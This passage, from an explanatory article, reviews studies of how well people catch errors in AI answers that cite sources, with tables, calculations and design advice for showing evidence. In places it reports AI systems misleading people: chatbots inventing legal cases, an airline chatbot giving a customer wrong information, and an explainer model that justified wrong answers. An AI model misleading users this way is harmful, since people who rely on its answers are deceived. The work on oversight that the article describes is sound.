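| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
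| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the averages above them. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then

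accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × d − 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.3 × (2d − 1)

For the group with explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a *d* of about 0.41.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the group with explanations was clearly worse than the others at catching errors. Overall accuracy obscures this because 70% of the answers were right, so someone who accepted every answer without reading would score 70%. The group with explanations accepted nearly every answer, so doing better on the right answers made up for much of what they lost on the wrong ones.

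Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for a better model. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and each group behaved as before, the group with explanations would have the highest accuracy, at 95%, but would miss almost three in five errors. A company choosing an interface should measure how many errors its readers catch and report that number separately from accuracy.

People who saw the passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, which someone would have to recheck in practice. Rejecting a right answer usually only wastes time, but an accepted error ends up in the report.

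#### Answers that combine several facts

The kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, such as all the threats to an animal, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

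Irons and colleagues suggest that a few paragraphs may leave out some of what readers need to confirm a combined answer. Readers who can't confirm every part may then reject the answer, which would explain why the passage group accepted the fewest answers. Readers given an explanation may accept the answer because checking it is too much work. These comparisons were exploratory, so another experiment should test them.

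#### How far the result extends

The explanations in this experiment were probably worse than they had to be. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed that model to justify the answer, and it only sometimes flagged a wrong one. A model with neutral instructions might have helped people catch more errors. Its explanations could still mislead people when it was wrong, because participants shown explanations trusted the original AI more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those shown the full document and 4.3 for those shown passages).

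The analysis also left out most work by people who hadn't opened the supporting passages, so the 81% roughly reflects how well readers can do when they look at them. If a reader opens one citation in ten and catches 81% of the errors there, they will catch only about 8% of all errors.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 people thinking aloud as they answered factual questions with ChatGPT. After checking the sources for an incorrect ChatGPT answer, participants gave the correct answer in seven cases and still agreed with ChatGPT in four. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's answer about how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. The participant then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

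A larger experiment in the same paper varied whether answers came with sources, an explanation, both or neither. According to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This result may be compatible with the finding that even invalid links raise trust, because participants in those experiments were asked how much they trusted an answer, whereas participants in this one had a question to answer and sources they could open.

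### Do warnings help?

A company could also warn readers that the model makes mistakes. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and has trouble with complex mathematics. The students then used ChatGPT for both kinds of task. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on whether students checked the mathematics, which they rarely did. Some said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others said the time limit had stopped them from checking.

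If readers of financial reports behave like these students, a warning will lead few of them to redo the division behind the 4.5% in the budget sentence. They won't need to if software calculates the figure. A reader might be more willing to question the claim about the competitor's launch, but only if the table is nearby.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies to see what they imply about assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees. They separate three steps that researchers often conflate: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it. A manager might doubt the claim about the competitor, find nothing about it in the table, and still forward the sentence because a meeting is about to start. Most of the studies measured only whether people acted on the answer, so they can't show which step failed.

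General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how closely medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but no less influenced by specific false claims. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, although few studies have tried it.

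A warning may not protect the organisation either. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Customers who get an answer from a company's assistant have little reason to search its site for another. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of how people respond to such assistants, so nobody knows how many customers check the answers.

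Warnings attached to particular statements look more promising. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes a text editor that warned people when a suggested edit added new information, and helped them verify it. People rejected 23.4% of inaccurate edits without this support and 43.5% with it, so they still let more than half into the text. They did the unsupported task first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

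### What to show beside a claim

Irons's results favour showing the evidence beside the claim, so that nobody has to open a link to see it. For the budget shortfall, a reader could see this:

| Claim | Evidence shown with it |
|---|---|
| Revenue was 4.5% under budget | Budget $500,000; actual $478,400; 21,600 ÷ 500,000 = 4.32% |
| A competitor's launch cut unit sales | No source found |

Showing the calculation matters as much as showing the cells, because few readers will do the division themselves. This display should make errors easier to see, but readers may still miss them. In the test of SymGen, the system that replaces numbers with references, people worked faster when they could hover over a figure to see its source, but they did not find more errors.

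The second row needs a rule that lets the software show nothing. The software in Irons's experiment always returned the three closest paragraphs, even for an invented answer. For the competitor's launch, the same approach could return the row for unit sales, which a hurried reader might take as support. Claims that combine several facts need a passage for each fact and a link to the full document, since the passages may leave out something important.

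Readers also need to know which claims nobody has verified. However, when Li and Aral tested highlighting that showed how confident the model was in each part of an answer, it lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. Readers may become suspicious of a whole report if it is full of coloured text. It is probably better to mark only claims that lack a source or have failed a check, and to state the problem in words. Software can reliably detect missing citations. Flags from a model judge are less suitable for readers because most of them are false when errors are rare, so a reviewer should check them before publication.

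A second model's assurance should not replace the source. A model can still help by finding the relevant passage or choosing which claims a person should review. But if readers see its verdict, such as "An AI has checked this answer", they may stop checking for themselves. Irons and colleagues propose testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer. Earlier research suggests that these may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

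### Would professionals do better?

Irons's participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. An accountant who has to sign a report has more to lose from an error and knows what the figures should look like. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals might be less willing to accept a model's explanation, but did not test this. None of these experiments measured how well accountants, doctors or lawyers catch errors in the kind of cited reports they use at work.

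The limited evidence about professionals suggests that many don't check citations carefully. In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of 75 authors who used AI, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to worse habits.

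AI errors also reach the courts. Scientific American reports that researcher Damien Charlotin's database lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more in the next sentence. The database can't show what share of lawyers check their citations, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no record.

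The experiments also had far more errors than a good report does. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions in Yazan's experiment, and 30% of the answers in Irons's were wrong. Trust falls when people notice errors, so reviewers have little reason to stay alert when a system rarely makes them. A reviewer who has just compared 99 correct figures with their cells may look less carefully at the hundredth.

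A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before publication. It should then tell the reviewers which ones they missed. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reported by Scientific American, people deferred less to faulty AI when they received feedback on each of their answers and cash for correct ones, though they still followed it some of the time.
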